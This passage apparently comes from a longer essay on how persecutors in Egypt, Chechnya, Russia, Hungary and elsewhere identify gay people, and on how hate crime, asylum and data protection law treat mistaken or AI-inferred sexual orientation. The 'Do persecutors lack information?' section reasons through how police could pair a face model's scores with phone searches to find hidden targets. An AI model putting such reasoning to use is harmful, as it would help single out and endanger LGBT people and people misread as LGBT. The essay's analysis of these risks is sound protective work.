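Phone searches were even more common. Human Rights Watch documented 45 arrests of 40 people in Egypt, Jordan, Lebanon and Tunisia, and officers searched the person's phone every time, mostly by force or under threat of violence. Selfies, chats or just having a gay dating app could be enough for a prosecution. A 25-year-old transgender woman from Jordan said that officers also copied contact details from her WhatsApp to entrap her friends.

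Officers can choose whose phone to search for a slight reason. In September 2017 a woman raised a rainbow flag at a concert in Cairo, and a photograph of her spread on Facebook. Egyptian police went through video of the concert, set up fake dating profiles and rounded up hundreds of people on the street because of how they looked. Officers who pick people out by eye are making the same kind of guess as a face model, probably less accurately, since human judges did worse than the model in the 2018 study of dating photographs.

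Private individuals use fake profiles too. Human Rights Watch counted 17 cases of extortion on dating apps and social media, often by people who pretended to be LGBT to win the victim's trust. Six of the victims went to the authorities, who arrested all six. In Morocco in April 2020, people created fake accounts on gay dating apps and posted photographs of the men they found there, with insults and threats. One 23-year-old student had slept on the street for three days because his brother had thrown him out.

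### How one phone led to a purge in Chechnya

In late February 2017, police in Argun, a town in the Russian republic of Chechnya, detained a young man who was under the influence of drugs. On his phone they found intimate photographs and messages that showed he was gay. According to Human Rights Watch's *They Have Long Arms and They Can Find Me* (2017), officers tortured him for the names of other gay men, detained those men, searched their phones and tortured them for more names.

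One detainee, whom Human Rights Watch calls Magomed, was among four gay men at a secret site in Argun on his first night. By the end of the week there were 20. The purge had apparently affected more than 100 people by early April, although Human Rights Watch interviewed only six former detainees and two others. In three weeks, 75 people contacted a hotline run by the Russian LGBT Network, a rights group, and 52 of them had been detained and tortured.

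The MIT students who predicted which men were gay from their Facebook friends relied on the same fact as the Chechen police, that gay men tend to know other gay men. The police had much stronger evidence than a list of friends because they could read men's messages.

Officials then exposed the men to their families. They summoned fathers, brothers and uncles, made each detainee confess in front of them, and hinted that the family should remove the stain on its honour. Former detainees believed that relatives had killed two men after their release, though Human Rights Watch could not confirm any deaths.

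A second wave of detentions began at the end of 2018. Human Rights Watch (2019) cites a complaint by the Russian LGBT Network that police in Grozny, the Chechen capital, had rounded up and abused 14 men in two months. Four men told Human Rights Watch that officers had tortured them to make them identify others, as in the first wave.

### Raids in Russia since 2023

In November 2023 Russia's Supreme Court declared the "international LGBT movement" extremist, although no organisation of that name exists. Within days police raided several venues in Moscow, including a nightclub and a men's sauna. Witnesses told journalists that officers checked and photographed guests' documents.

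Such photographs give the police a list of people who were in a gay venue on a particular night. Some will be straight friends and bar staff, but that matters little under the ruling, because Russian authorities can punish what people do without establishing whether they are gay. In early 2024 investigators in Orenburg opened a criminal case against staff of a gay bar, and a court in Nizhny Novgorod jailed a woman for five days over rainbow-coloured earrings, a case in which a model that inferred her sexual orientation would have been no use to the court.

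### How persecutors treat people they may have got wrong

Human Rights Watch writes that security forces in the five countries targeted people for their "presumed or actual" orientation. But all the victims it interviewed were LGBT, and most came to it through LGBT and digital rights groups. A straight man police had mistaken for gay would have had little reason to contact such groups, so the interviews can't show how often police made that mistake. There is some indirect evidence of how police would treat him.

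Some detainees said that officers who found nothing incriminating on their phones installed dating apps, uploaded photographs and wrote fake chats. An empty phone would therefore not have protected a straight man. This weakens the argument that a search is more dangerous for a gay man because only his phone holds proof. Searching a gay man's phone is still more dangerous for his friends, since real chats can lead police to them or to a boyfriend in a way that invented chats can't.

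In Chechnya, a man whom Human Rights Watch calls Zurab deleted his messages with other gay men while a policeman waited for him to get dressed. Officials confronted him with two acquaintances who had named him. He insisted the two were lying, and they eventually agreed, saying they had lied to avoid more torture. His captors beat him and gave him electric shocks, and after a week they said they had no evidence that he was gay. They let him go but told him they would keep an eye on him.

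Zurab was gay, but his captors treated him as someone they might have detained by mistake, so his case probably shows roughly what a straight man could have expected. They tortured him before they had any proof and still suspected him after they failed to find any.

Several other former detainees convinced their relatives that police had seized them by mistake. One told his family that another man had falsely named him to stop his own torture. They believed him because they knew that people under torture say all sorts of things. Forced naming surely produces some false positives too.

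The same man thought his relatives would kill him if they found out for sure that he was gay. The police had been willing to torture men over a single name, but his family wanted to be certain. Even within one town, some persecutors would act on a model's uncertain prediction that someone is gay and others would not.

### A priest and his phone's location data

In July 2021 the Catholic news site The Pillar reported that Grindr had been used almost daily during parts of 2018, 2019 and 2020 on a phone belonging to a priest who was general secretary of the US bishops' conference. He resigned shortly before the article appeared. The Pillar had obtained commercial records of the signals that phone apps send out, without anyone entrapping him or searching his phone.

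Apps can pass a phone's location to advertising companies, and brokers resell these records. The records carry a code for each phone instead of the owner's name. The Pillar matched one phone to the priest because the phone kept appearing at places connected with him, such as his office and residence. In 2023 The Washington Post reported that a Catholic group in Colorado had spent millions of dollars on such data and passed information about priests to their bishops.

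The difficult step was identifying the phone's owner. Once The Pillar had done that, the app was strong evidence of the owner's sexual interests, though still an inference. Someone may install a gay dating app out of curiosity, but he is unlikely to use it almost every day for months. Misidentifying the owner was a bigger risk, and the match with several places made that less likely.

The case shows that strangers can use data to expose a secret someone had kept from his colleagues, which is what critics of the face models fear. But a persecutor might not bother with faces, because a record of app use is much better evidence than a clean-shaven chin or a bright photograph, and brokers were already selling these records. They cover only people who use such apps, however.

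### Cameras that identify people

Facial recognition identifies a person from their face, while a model that infers sexual orientation guesses a trait and doesn't need the person's name. Reports about cameras and gay people sometimes treat the two as the same, but their errors differ. A facial recognition error at a march may lead police to fine someone who was never there, while an inference error may lead them to believe a straight person is gay, whether or not that person marched.

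In March 2025 Hungary became the first European Union country to outlaw LGBTI-themed assemblies, according to ILGA-Europe's *Annual Review 2026 Hungary* (2026). Organisers and participants risked fines. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), a human rights group, noted that the same law let the authorities use facial recognition to identify people suspected of any petty offence. A constitutional amendment followed in April.

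Police banned that year's Pride marches in Budapest and Pécs, and the Supreme Court upheld every ban that organisers challenged, according to Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Hungary 2025*. Both marches still went ahead. Estimates of the Budapest turnout range from a quarter of a million people to the organisers' figure of 350,000 to 400,000. Police did not intervene, and the authorities later dropped the case against the organisers.

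A crowd of that size must have included many straight people. They were as liable to a fine as gay marchers because the offence was attending, so police did not need to guess who was gay. A later official could still use a record of who marched as a clue to sexual orientation, though it would be a poor one.

Viktor Orbán's party lost power in the spring of 2026, and Péter Magyar became prime minister in May. The 2025 rules remained in force at first. HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026) reports that six civil society groups asked the new government in June to repeal them, saying the facial recognition power was obviously meant to frighten people away from Pride.

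The police nonetheless accepted the 2026 march. Szabolcs Hegyi, a lawyer at the civil liberties group TASZ, suspected that Orbán had ordered the 2025 ban and that the change of government explained the lack of one in 2026 (Czene, 2026, *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*). Magyar told Hungarian television that the police could have allowed the 2025 march under the existing rules (RTL, 2026, *A Pride-törvény módosítását és az azonos neműek házasságát is megvitatná a kormány*). He said his government was ready to change the rules if civil or professional groups thought this necessary.

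On October 13, 2026, Hungary's parliament repealed the ban on showing or promoting homosexuality to minors, by 139 votes to 51 according to Bayer's *Kurswechsel in Ungarn* (2026). The ban on marches relied on that provision and has lost most of its basis. The facial recognition power is separate because it covers every petty offence. Robson does not mention it among the changes in *Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures* (2026), and it may still be in force. Human Rights Watch had warned in September, in *Reforms to Hungary's Anti-LGBT Laws Welcome, but More to Do* (2026), that "the job is not finished".

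Some gay bars have also chosen to use face scanners. Hutt-Dixon (2026) reports in *Why are face scanners popping up at gay bars?* that Mix, Badlands and Toad Hall, in San Francisco's Castro district, check customers with PatronScan machines. The company markets the model at Mix as a way to catch fake IDs and keep track of unruly customers. One Reddit user linked its arrival there to a violent incident the year before.

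The scanners identify customers but do not infer their sexual orientation. But if a bar or its supplier keeps the records, it has a list of named people who went to a gay bar, much like the one the Moscow police seem to have made by photographing documents. Few customers in San Francisco have much to fear from such a list, but a visitor from a country that imprisons gay men has more to lose if it leaks, whether he is gay or only came along with a friend.

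### Has anyone used a model to choose victims?

There appears to be no confirmed case of anyone using a model that infers sexual orientation to choose whom to attack, arrest or blackmail. In the cases above, persecutors relied on fake profiles, phones, names, venues and location records. Human Rights Watch describes police in the Middle East and North Africa monitoring social media by hand.

Persecutors have therefore done a great deal of harm without such a model. Kosinski and Wang's method has been public since 2017, so a security service that wanted its own version has had about nine years to build one. Journalists would probably have discovered widespread use, since they uncovered the Chechen purge about five weeks after it began. No case has been confirmed, which suggests that most persecutors either have not thought of using such a model or do not think it worth the trouble.

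Occasional police use of a model that infers sexual orientation would be much harder to detect. Human rights researchers learn about police methods mainly from survivors and court files. A man entrapped on Grindr may recognise the officer afterwards, but a man flagged by a model would know only that the police had stopped him. In March 2017 Chechen officials pulled a man called Aslan out of his car at a checkpoint in Grozny without explanation. A detainee had probably named him, but he could not have known that from what he saw at the checkpoint.

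Human Rights Watch's work on the Middle East and North Africa deliberately left out spyware and other advanced surveillance, so it can't rule out their use. QueerAF's *AI was set up to fail LGBTQIA+ people* (2026) quotes the anthropologist Mary L. Gray on a related problem with AI in general, that as its judgments spread at scale, it becomes harder to see who made them or who is responsible.

The record so far is also of limited use for predicting the next few years, because chatbots and downloadable models have made AI guesses about sexual orientation much easier to get than they were in 2017.

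### Do persecutors lack information?

A sceptic can argue that persecutors lack motive or impunity rather than information, since they already have more information than they use. Chechnya is good evidence for this view. Police there already knew who some gay men were, because they had blackmailed them for years. In autumn 2016 officials used a fake date to trap a student, broke his jaw and made him pay several thousand dollars for their silence. Human Rights Watch argues that longstanding hostility to gay people does not explain the purge a few months later, because senior officials ordered it. Those orders gave the police the permission they needed.

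Impunity then made a repeat more likely. Human Rights Watch said the lack of any effective investigation into the 2017 purge had "sanctioned" the second wave. In the Middle East and North Africa, it blames laws against same-sex conduct, vague morality offences and the failure to punish abusers. The six people who were arrested after reporting extortion would have been no safer without models that infer sexual orientation.

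Hungary also supports the sceptic, because it suggests that a country's politics can matter more than its technology. The police had the same legal power to identify marchers in June 2025 and June 2026, but they banned the first march and accepted the second. The main change between the two was the government. Even in 2025, the police held back when an enormous crowd defied the ban.

But these cases explain why persecution starts and stops better than they explain who gets caught. Each existing method has a blind spot:

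| Method | What the persecutor needs first | Who is likely to escape |
|---|---|---|
| Fake profile | A dating app or social network | People who never meet strangers that way |
| Phone search | Someone to stop | People with nothing on their phones, unless officers plant it |
| Forced naming | A detainee | People whom no detainee knows to be gay |
| Raid | A known venue | People who avoid gay venues |
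| App location data | A seller | People who don't use gay apps |
| Facial recognition | Pictures of an event | People who stayed away |
| Inference from photographs | Photographs of anyone | People whom the model scores as straight |

The first six methods would miss a married man who uses no gay apps, avoids gay bars and has told nobody he is gay, unless police stopped him by chance. Only inference could find him if nobody suspects him. It's uncertain how well a model would do this, since nobody has shown that the face models work on men who hide their sexuality.

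People targeted by a model would also have less warning. Two men told Human Rights Watch that they fled Chechnya after learning that police had captured men whose phones held compromising information about them. They could work out that they were next because they knew who had their messages. If a model flagged a man from an old photograph, no friend's arrest would alert him.

The sceptic's argument is weakest when the persecutor is a relative, a neighbour or a blackmailer. A father may be willing to hurt his gay son and confident that nobody will punish him, so the son is safe only because the father doesn't know. The detainee who feared that his family would kill him if they found out about his sexuality was in this position. A score alone would not have given his relatives the certainty they wanted, but it could have prompted them to search his phone.

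Entrapment takes police time for every victim, because someone has to write the messages and go to the meeting. A model can score thousands of photographs overnight, and police could then search only the phones of the people with the highest scores. This is the most plausible way for a weak model to do serious harm, because the phone searches would make up for its poor accuracy. A police force that already has more suspects than it can detain would gain little from the model, but one that had run out of names could use it to find more people.

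AI inference would give the police extra names, but with many more mistakes. Detainees who name a lover are usually right, and daily use of a gay app is usually reliable evidence. A face model used to search everybody would mostly flag straight people. Inference would therefore probably add a small number of well-hidden gay men and a much larger number of straight people to the present victims. In Chechnya or Egypt, the police would probably have beaten many of them before finding out who was gay.

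## How the law treats mistaken and inferred identity

When police or a gang beat a straight man because they think he is gay, lawyers have to decide whether an anti-gay crime has taken place. Asylum officials face a similar problem if he flees abroad, and so do data regulators if somebody stores a false guess about his sexual orientation. Legislators and judges have mostly concluded that his actual identity doesn't matter. They disagree more about what the person who misidentified him must have been thinking, and about how early the law should step in.

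### Attacks on people wrongly taken for gay

The main federal hate crime law in the United States is section 249 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which Congress passed in 2009. It applies to anyone who wilfully injures a person because of the "actual or perceived" sexual orientation "of any person". The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, or life if the victim dies.

The statute refers to the orientation "of any person", so it need not be the victim's. Bullies in Washington State often picked on students for defending gay people or having gay friends. If one of them broke such a student's nose for that reason, the statute could apply even if nobody ever thought the student was gay.

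The statute is narrow in other ways. It requires bodily injury, or an attempt to cause it with fire, a gun or another dangerous weapon, and purely emotional harm doesn't count. In cases about sexual orientation, but not race, prosecutors must also show a link to interstate commerce, such as a weapon that has crossed a state line. Using a "facility" of interstate commerce is enough, and courts generally treat the internet as one, so an attacker's use of an online chatbot to find his victim might meet this requirement.

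In England and Wales, the *Sentencing Act 2020* requires a court to treat hostility related to sexual orientation as making an offence more serious, and to say so in open court. Prosecutors can prove this hostility in either of two ways. They can show that, during the offence or immediately before or after it, the offender demonstrated hostility based on the victim's sexual orientation "or presumed sexual orientation", where "presumed" means presumed by the offender. Or they can show that hostility towards people of a particular orientation at least partly motivated the offence.

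The first route avoids much of the difficulty that divided the juries after José Sucuzhañay's death. Under the English provision, an anti-gay slur shouted just before the attack would probably be enough, and it wouldn't matter that the attacker was also angry with José for kicking the car.

The English wording gives less protection to a straight man with gay friends. For race and religion, the act counts someone who associates with a group as a member of it, but it has no such rule for sexual orientation. If attackers know he is straight and beat him for going to a gay couple's party, prosecutors can use only the second route, which requires them to prove motive.

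Hostility over sexual orientation currently affects only the sentence for an ordinary offence, whereas racial or religious hostility can turn an assault, criminal damage, harassment or a public order offence into a separate, aggravated one. Section 145 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extends those aggravated offences to cover hostility over sexual orientation, again including orientation that the offender only presumes. The section was not yet in force in late July 2026, and ministers are to set its start date by regulations.

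### Choosing a gay victim without hating him

On October 8, 2006, several young men in Brooklyn wanted someone to rob. According to the evidence in the New York Supreme Court's *People v Fox* (2007), Anthony Fortunato told two of them that he had robbed gay men before after contacting them by computer, and that it was easy. They went into a gay chat room, found Michael Sandy and lured him to a beach with a promise of sex. When they attacked him, he ran onto a highway, where a car hit him. He later died.

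Three defendants asked Jill Konviser, the trial judge, to dismiss the hate crime charges. They said they had wanted money and drugs, felt no hatred towards Sandy, and picked him as an "easy mark" who probably wouldn't resist much.

Konviser refused. New York's statute applies when an offender selects a victim, wholly or in substantial part, because of a belief about someone's sexual orientation, "regardless of whether the belief or perception is correct". The defendants pointed out that the legislature had introduced the law with findings about bias, prejudice and hatred. Konviser held that those findings explained why the legislature wanted heavier sentences and added nothing for prosecutors to prove. She also noted that, under the statute, it isn't enough that the victim is gay. The prosecution has to show that the offender chose him because of a belief about his sexual orientation.

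The Advocate (2007) reported that a jury acquitted John Fox of murder but convicted him of manslaughter as a hate crime. The New York Appellate Division's *People v Fortunato* (2010) records the same manslaughter conviction for Fortunato.

The defendants had a point, because it is odd to punish a calculating robber under a law that most people think is aimed at bigots. But gay men are in more danger than their neighbours whether the robber hates them or is indifferent to them. Under Konviser's reading, a jury also does not have to work out what a defendant felt when there is good evidence of how he chose his victim.

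The difference between selection and hostility would matter a great deal if criminals started using models that infer sexual orientation. A robber with a list of men flagged as gay might target them without disliking gay people, because closeted men are unlikely to call the police. The table applies the wording of the two laws to four imaginary cases, and its answers are not court rulings.

| Case | New York | England and Wales |
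|---|---|---|
| Men shouting anti-gay slurs beat a straight man they take for gay | Covered if they chose him for that reason; the slurs are evidence of it | Covered |
| A robber picks a gay man as an easy target and shows no hostility | Covered | Probably not covered |
| A robber picks a straight man as an easy target because a model flagged him as gay | Covered if the robber believed the flag | Probably not covered |
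| Men who hate gay people beat a straight man for having gay friends | Probably covered | Covered if prosecutors prove the motive |

The third case is harder if the robber understands base rates. Suppose he knows that only 15% of the people on his list are gay and robs them anyway, hoping to hit one who won't report it. He doesn't believe that any particular victim is gay, but he does believe that each is more likely to be gay than a man picked at random, which is arguably "a belief or perception regarding" sexual orientation. The English law's word "presumed" fits him less well, because people don't usually presume something they think is probably false. Legislators wrote both laws with attackers in mind who had reached a conclusion about their victim's orientation.

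The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, commits in its *Public statement on prosecuting homophobic, biphobic and transphobic hate crime* to accepting the victim's perspective even when it lacks the evidence to prosecute an offence as a hate crime. This helps victims feel taken seriously, but the sentence still depends on what the court can establish about the offender.

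### Asylum for people whom persecutors wrongly think are gay

A refugee is, roughly, someone with a well-founded fear of persecution because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. Many countries accept that gay people are such a group. A straight man whose government believes he is gay faces the group's dangers without belonging to it.

In *Amanfi v. Ashcroft* (2003), the Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered the case of a man in that position. Kwasi Amanfi, from Ghana, landed in New York in December 2000 with a Canadian passport in another name. He testified that kidnappers had told him his father was dead because of his preaching, and that he thought they meant to use him as a human sacrifice. He said his grandfather had taught him that homosexuals were unfit for sacrifice, so he had sex with another captive to save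 them both.

The kidnappers caught them and took them to the police. Amanfi said that officers publicly announced that the two were homosexuals, and beat them daily until the other man died. Amanfi, who did not consider himself gay, escaped after more than two months in custody.

The Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews immigration judges' decisions, turned Amanfi down. It accepted that gay people were a protected group, but reasoned that he couldn't be a member because he had testified that he wasn't gay. Yet it also accepted that someone could win asylum over a political opinion that persecutors wrongly attributed to them.

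The appeals court found that the Board had departed from its earlier decisions without explaining why, and held that persecution on account of membership in a social group includes "what the persecutor perceives". The immigration service's general counsel had argued in 1993 that there was no logical reason to treat a mistaken belief about a person's politics differently from one about their social group. The phrase "on account of" refers to the persecutor's motive, and it applies to every trait the law lists.

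The immigration judge had thought Amanfi invented his story. The appeals court didn't decide whether it was true and sent the claim back to the Board. By then the government had deported him to Ghana.

European Union legislation contains the same rule. *Directive 2011/95/EU* (2011) makes it "immaterial whether the applicant actually possesses" the characteristic that attracts persecution, as long as the persecutor attributes it to him. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1347* (2024), which repealed the directive and has applied since July 2026, keeps this rule and binds officials directly, without the national laws that a directive needs to take effect.

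If officials took the rule on perceived identity seriously, they would have less reason to find out whether an applicant is gay. Czech officials measured men's arousal to test whether they were actually gay. But if people in a man's village have already tried to kill him because they think he is gay, the result of that test is irrelevant to his claim.

But the rule helps less when nobody at home suspects the applicant. He fears that people will find out he is gay, so officials go back to asking whether he is. They may also be tempted to tell him to be discreet. In a later case from the same appeals court, another man from Ghana had been violently outed by his father and neighbours. According to FindLaw, a legal reference site, the immigration judge thought he could live a full life there, especially if he kept his homosexuality secret. The law professor Arthur Leonard writes in *3rd Circuit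 Court of Appeals Orders Asylum for Gay Man From Ghana* that the appeals court seemed astonished by this treatment of the case, given that Ghana punished gay sex with up to three years in prison.

A government that scored every passport photograph for sexual orientation would weaken the advice to be discreet even further, because discretion wouldn't stop software from scoring a person's face. Some straight people would also become refugees because the software had wrongly flagged them as gay. A false flag in a police file is close to what the European rule means by attributing a characteristic, and an applicant who could prove the file existed would have a strong claim. But most people on such a list would never see it and would have to persuade officials that they were probably on it.

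Claims for protection from persecution require less certainty than a criminal conviction. For asylum in the United States, the applicant's fear must be well founded, and the Supreme Court suggested in 1987 that a one-in-ten chance of persecution could be enough. For withholding of removal, a separate form of protection, the applicant must show that persecution is more likely than not.

### Data that give someone away

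Unlike hate crime law and asylum law, European data protection law doesn't require anyone to be hostile. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts what organisations may do with information about people. Article 9 prohibits them from processing data on sensitive subjects such as health, religion and sexual orientation unless an exception applies, for example if the person has explicitly consented.

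In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on a Lithuanian law that required people running publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. Lithuania published parts of the declarations online, including the name of a spouse or partner. In case C-184/20, the court held that publishing the name counted as processing sensitive data under Article 9, because it could indirectly disclose the person's sexual orientation even if the declaration did not state it.

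The court went further in July 2023, in a dispute between Facebook's owner, Meta, and Germany's competition authority. Meta was collecting data about people's visits to other websites and apps and linking it to their Facebook accounts. The court ruled that Article 9 applies when someone visits a site connected with a sensitive subject and the processing allows sensitive information to be revealed, whether about a Facebook user or somebody else (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, 2023). The privacy professionals' association IAPP gives gay dating sites as one example in *Is this the end of consent-less tracking by online platforms*.

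In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, the CJEU held that the GDPR's prohibition on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. A straight man whose browsing history makes him look gay therefore has the same protection as a gay man.

The court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Athanasios Rantos, had dealt with a similar argument. A company could say that a visit to a gay news site shows only an interest in the subject, since people may visit out of curiosity. JD Supra, a legal news site, quotes him as doubting that it is relevant, or always possible, to separate people who are merely interested from people who belong to the group. Such curiosity causes errors when researchers infer sexual orientation from Facebook Likes, but the court did not treat it as a reason to withhold protection.

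Article 9 has an exception for data that people have "manifestly" made public themselves. The court held that visiting a site does not meet this standard, and that pressing a "Like" or "Share" button on another site does so only if the user has explicitly chosen, with full knowledge of the facts, to make this visible to an unlimited number of people.

Coming out in public doesn't let companies use whatever data they can get about a person's sexual orientation. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems mentioned being gay at a panel discussion in 2019, and complained that Facebook had shown him advertising aimed at gay people. The CJEU's *Maximilian Schrems v Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd* (2024) considered whether his remark let Meta use other data about his sexual orientation. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *What does the recent CJEU decision in Schrems v Meta mean*, the court read the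 exception for data a person has made public narrowly, and his remark did not entitle Meta to process related data from other sites and apps to personalise advertising. This is close to Rubel's idea that a person can be private towards one party and not towards another.

An obvious objection to these rulings is that they protect too much. If a partner's name is sensitive, a wedding photograph might be too, and so might a list of friends, a hotel booking for two or almost any long record of what somebody reads and buys. A regulator who enforced the rulings literally would have to treat most of the internet as sensitive data. The rulings concerned fairly direct clues, so judges could still draw a narrower line. But AI makes that line harder to draw, because when models can use weaker clues, more data "allow" a sensitive fact to be revealed.

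The GDPR also doesn't cover some of the people a gay man has most reason to fear. It exempts purely personal or household activity, so it doesn't apply to a father who studies his son's photographs with a program on his own computer. It exempts national security too. Police work falls under a separate directive, which lets officers process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary and the law provides safeguards.

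People can ask an organisation what data it holds about them and have errors corrected. Correction is enough for a straight man whom a company has flagged as gay, but a gay man's flag is accurate, so he needs the company to erase it. The regulation lets him demand this if the company had no lawful ground for creating the flag. Neither right is much use to someone who doesn't know that the company has flagged him.

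### The European ban on inferring orientation from faces

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2024, bans AI systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to "deduce or infer" their sexual orientation. Since February 2, 2025, nobody may sell or use such a system in the EU. The ban also covers inferences about race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs and sex life. Biometric data, such as facial images, are personal data that come from technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

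The ban applies whether or not the system is accurate, causes harm or bothers anyone. The imaginary advertising firm that scores the faces of passers-by would break it even in a city where nobody cares who is gay. No other major law comes closer to the sorting account. The passers-by couldn't make the system lawful by consenting, as they could under the GDPR.

The EU AI Act's ban applies only to systems that use biometric data. It doesn't cover a model that infers a man's orientation from his forum posts, Likes, list of friends or name, although such data can be better evidence than his face. For those inferences, Europeans have to rely on the GDPR.

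Dawei Wang found that a classifier could infer sexual orientation better than chance from a thin border of background around a dating photograph. A company could therefore claim that its model responds to lighting and wallpaper, which aren't characteristics of a person's body or behaviour. If the model takes in the whole picture, the company would have trouble proving this, and a regulator would have as much trouble disproving it.

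The ban is also hard to apply to chatbots. The act defines the systems it bans by their purpose of assigning people to categories, and a general vision-language model has no such purpose until a user gives it one. An employer who uploaded applicants' photographs and asked which of them were gay would struggle to defend doing so. A classmate who did the same out of curiosity would probably escape the ban, because the act's definition of a "deployer", someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, excludes purely personal use.

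The exceptions matter most when the threat comes from the state. The act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The ban also excludes the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, and its text refers to "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Read narrowly, this lets police sort a set of pictures by hair colour to find a suspect, but a broad reading would exempt them from much of the ban, which would be strange for a rule meant to protect people from being singled out. The GDPR's sister directive for the police would still apply, as would the general prohibition on discrimination.

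The ban also doesn't cover identifying individuals. Hungary's 2025 law was about identifying Pride marchers, and the act has separate rules for that. Research is exempt too, so scientists in Europe can still test whether models that infer sexual orientation work.

### The United States

No general federal law in the United States restricts guessing a person's sexual orientation. Section 249 applies once someone has injured a person or tried to do so with a weapon. If a company scores a million Americans for sexual orientation and sells the list, the statute doesn't apply to the company unless it takes part in the violence, for example by conspiring with the attackers.

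Some states have gone further. California's privacy law counts inferences about a consumer as personal information and treats information about sexual orientation as sensitive. Consumers can tell a business to limit its use of sensitive data, but unlike in Europe, the business may start using the data without consent. Colorado's privacy rules are closer to Europe's because they name "sensitive data inferences" as a category and generally require consent for them.

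The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 applies before any inference is made. A private company needs written consent before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry, whatever it wants the scan for, and people can sue without waiting for an official to act. The numbers that a face model computes from a photograph are arguably such a scan. If so, a man in Chicago could sue a company for computing them without his consent, and he wouldn't have to show that its model had guessed his orientation, rightly or wrongly. But the act exempts state and local government agencies, so he couldn't use it against the Chicago police.
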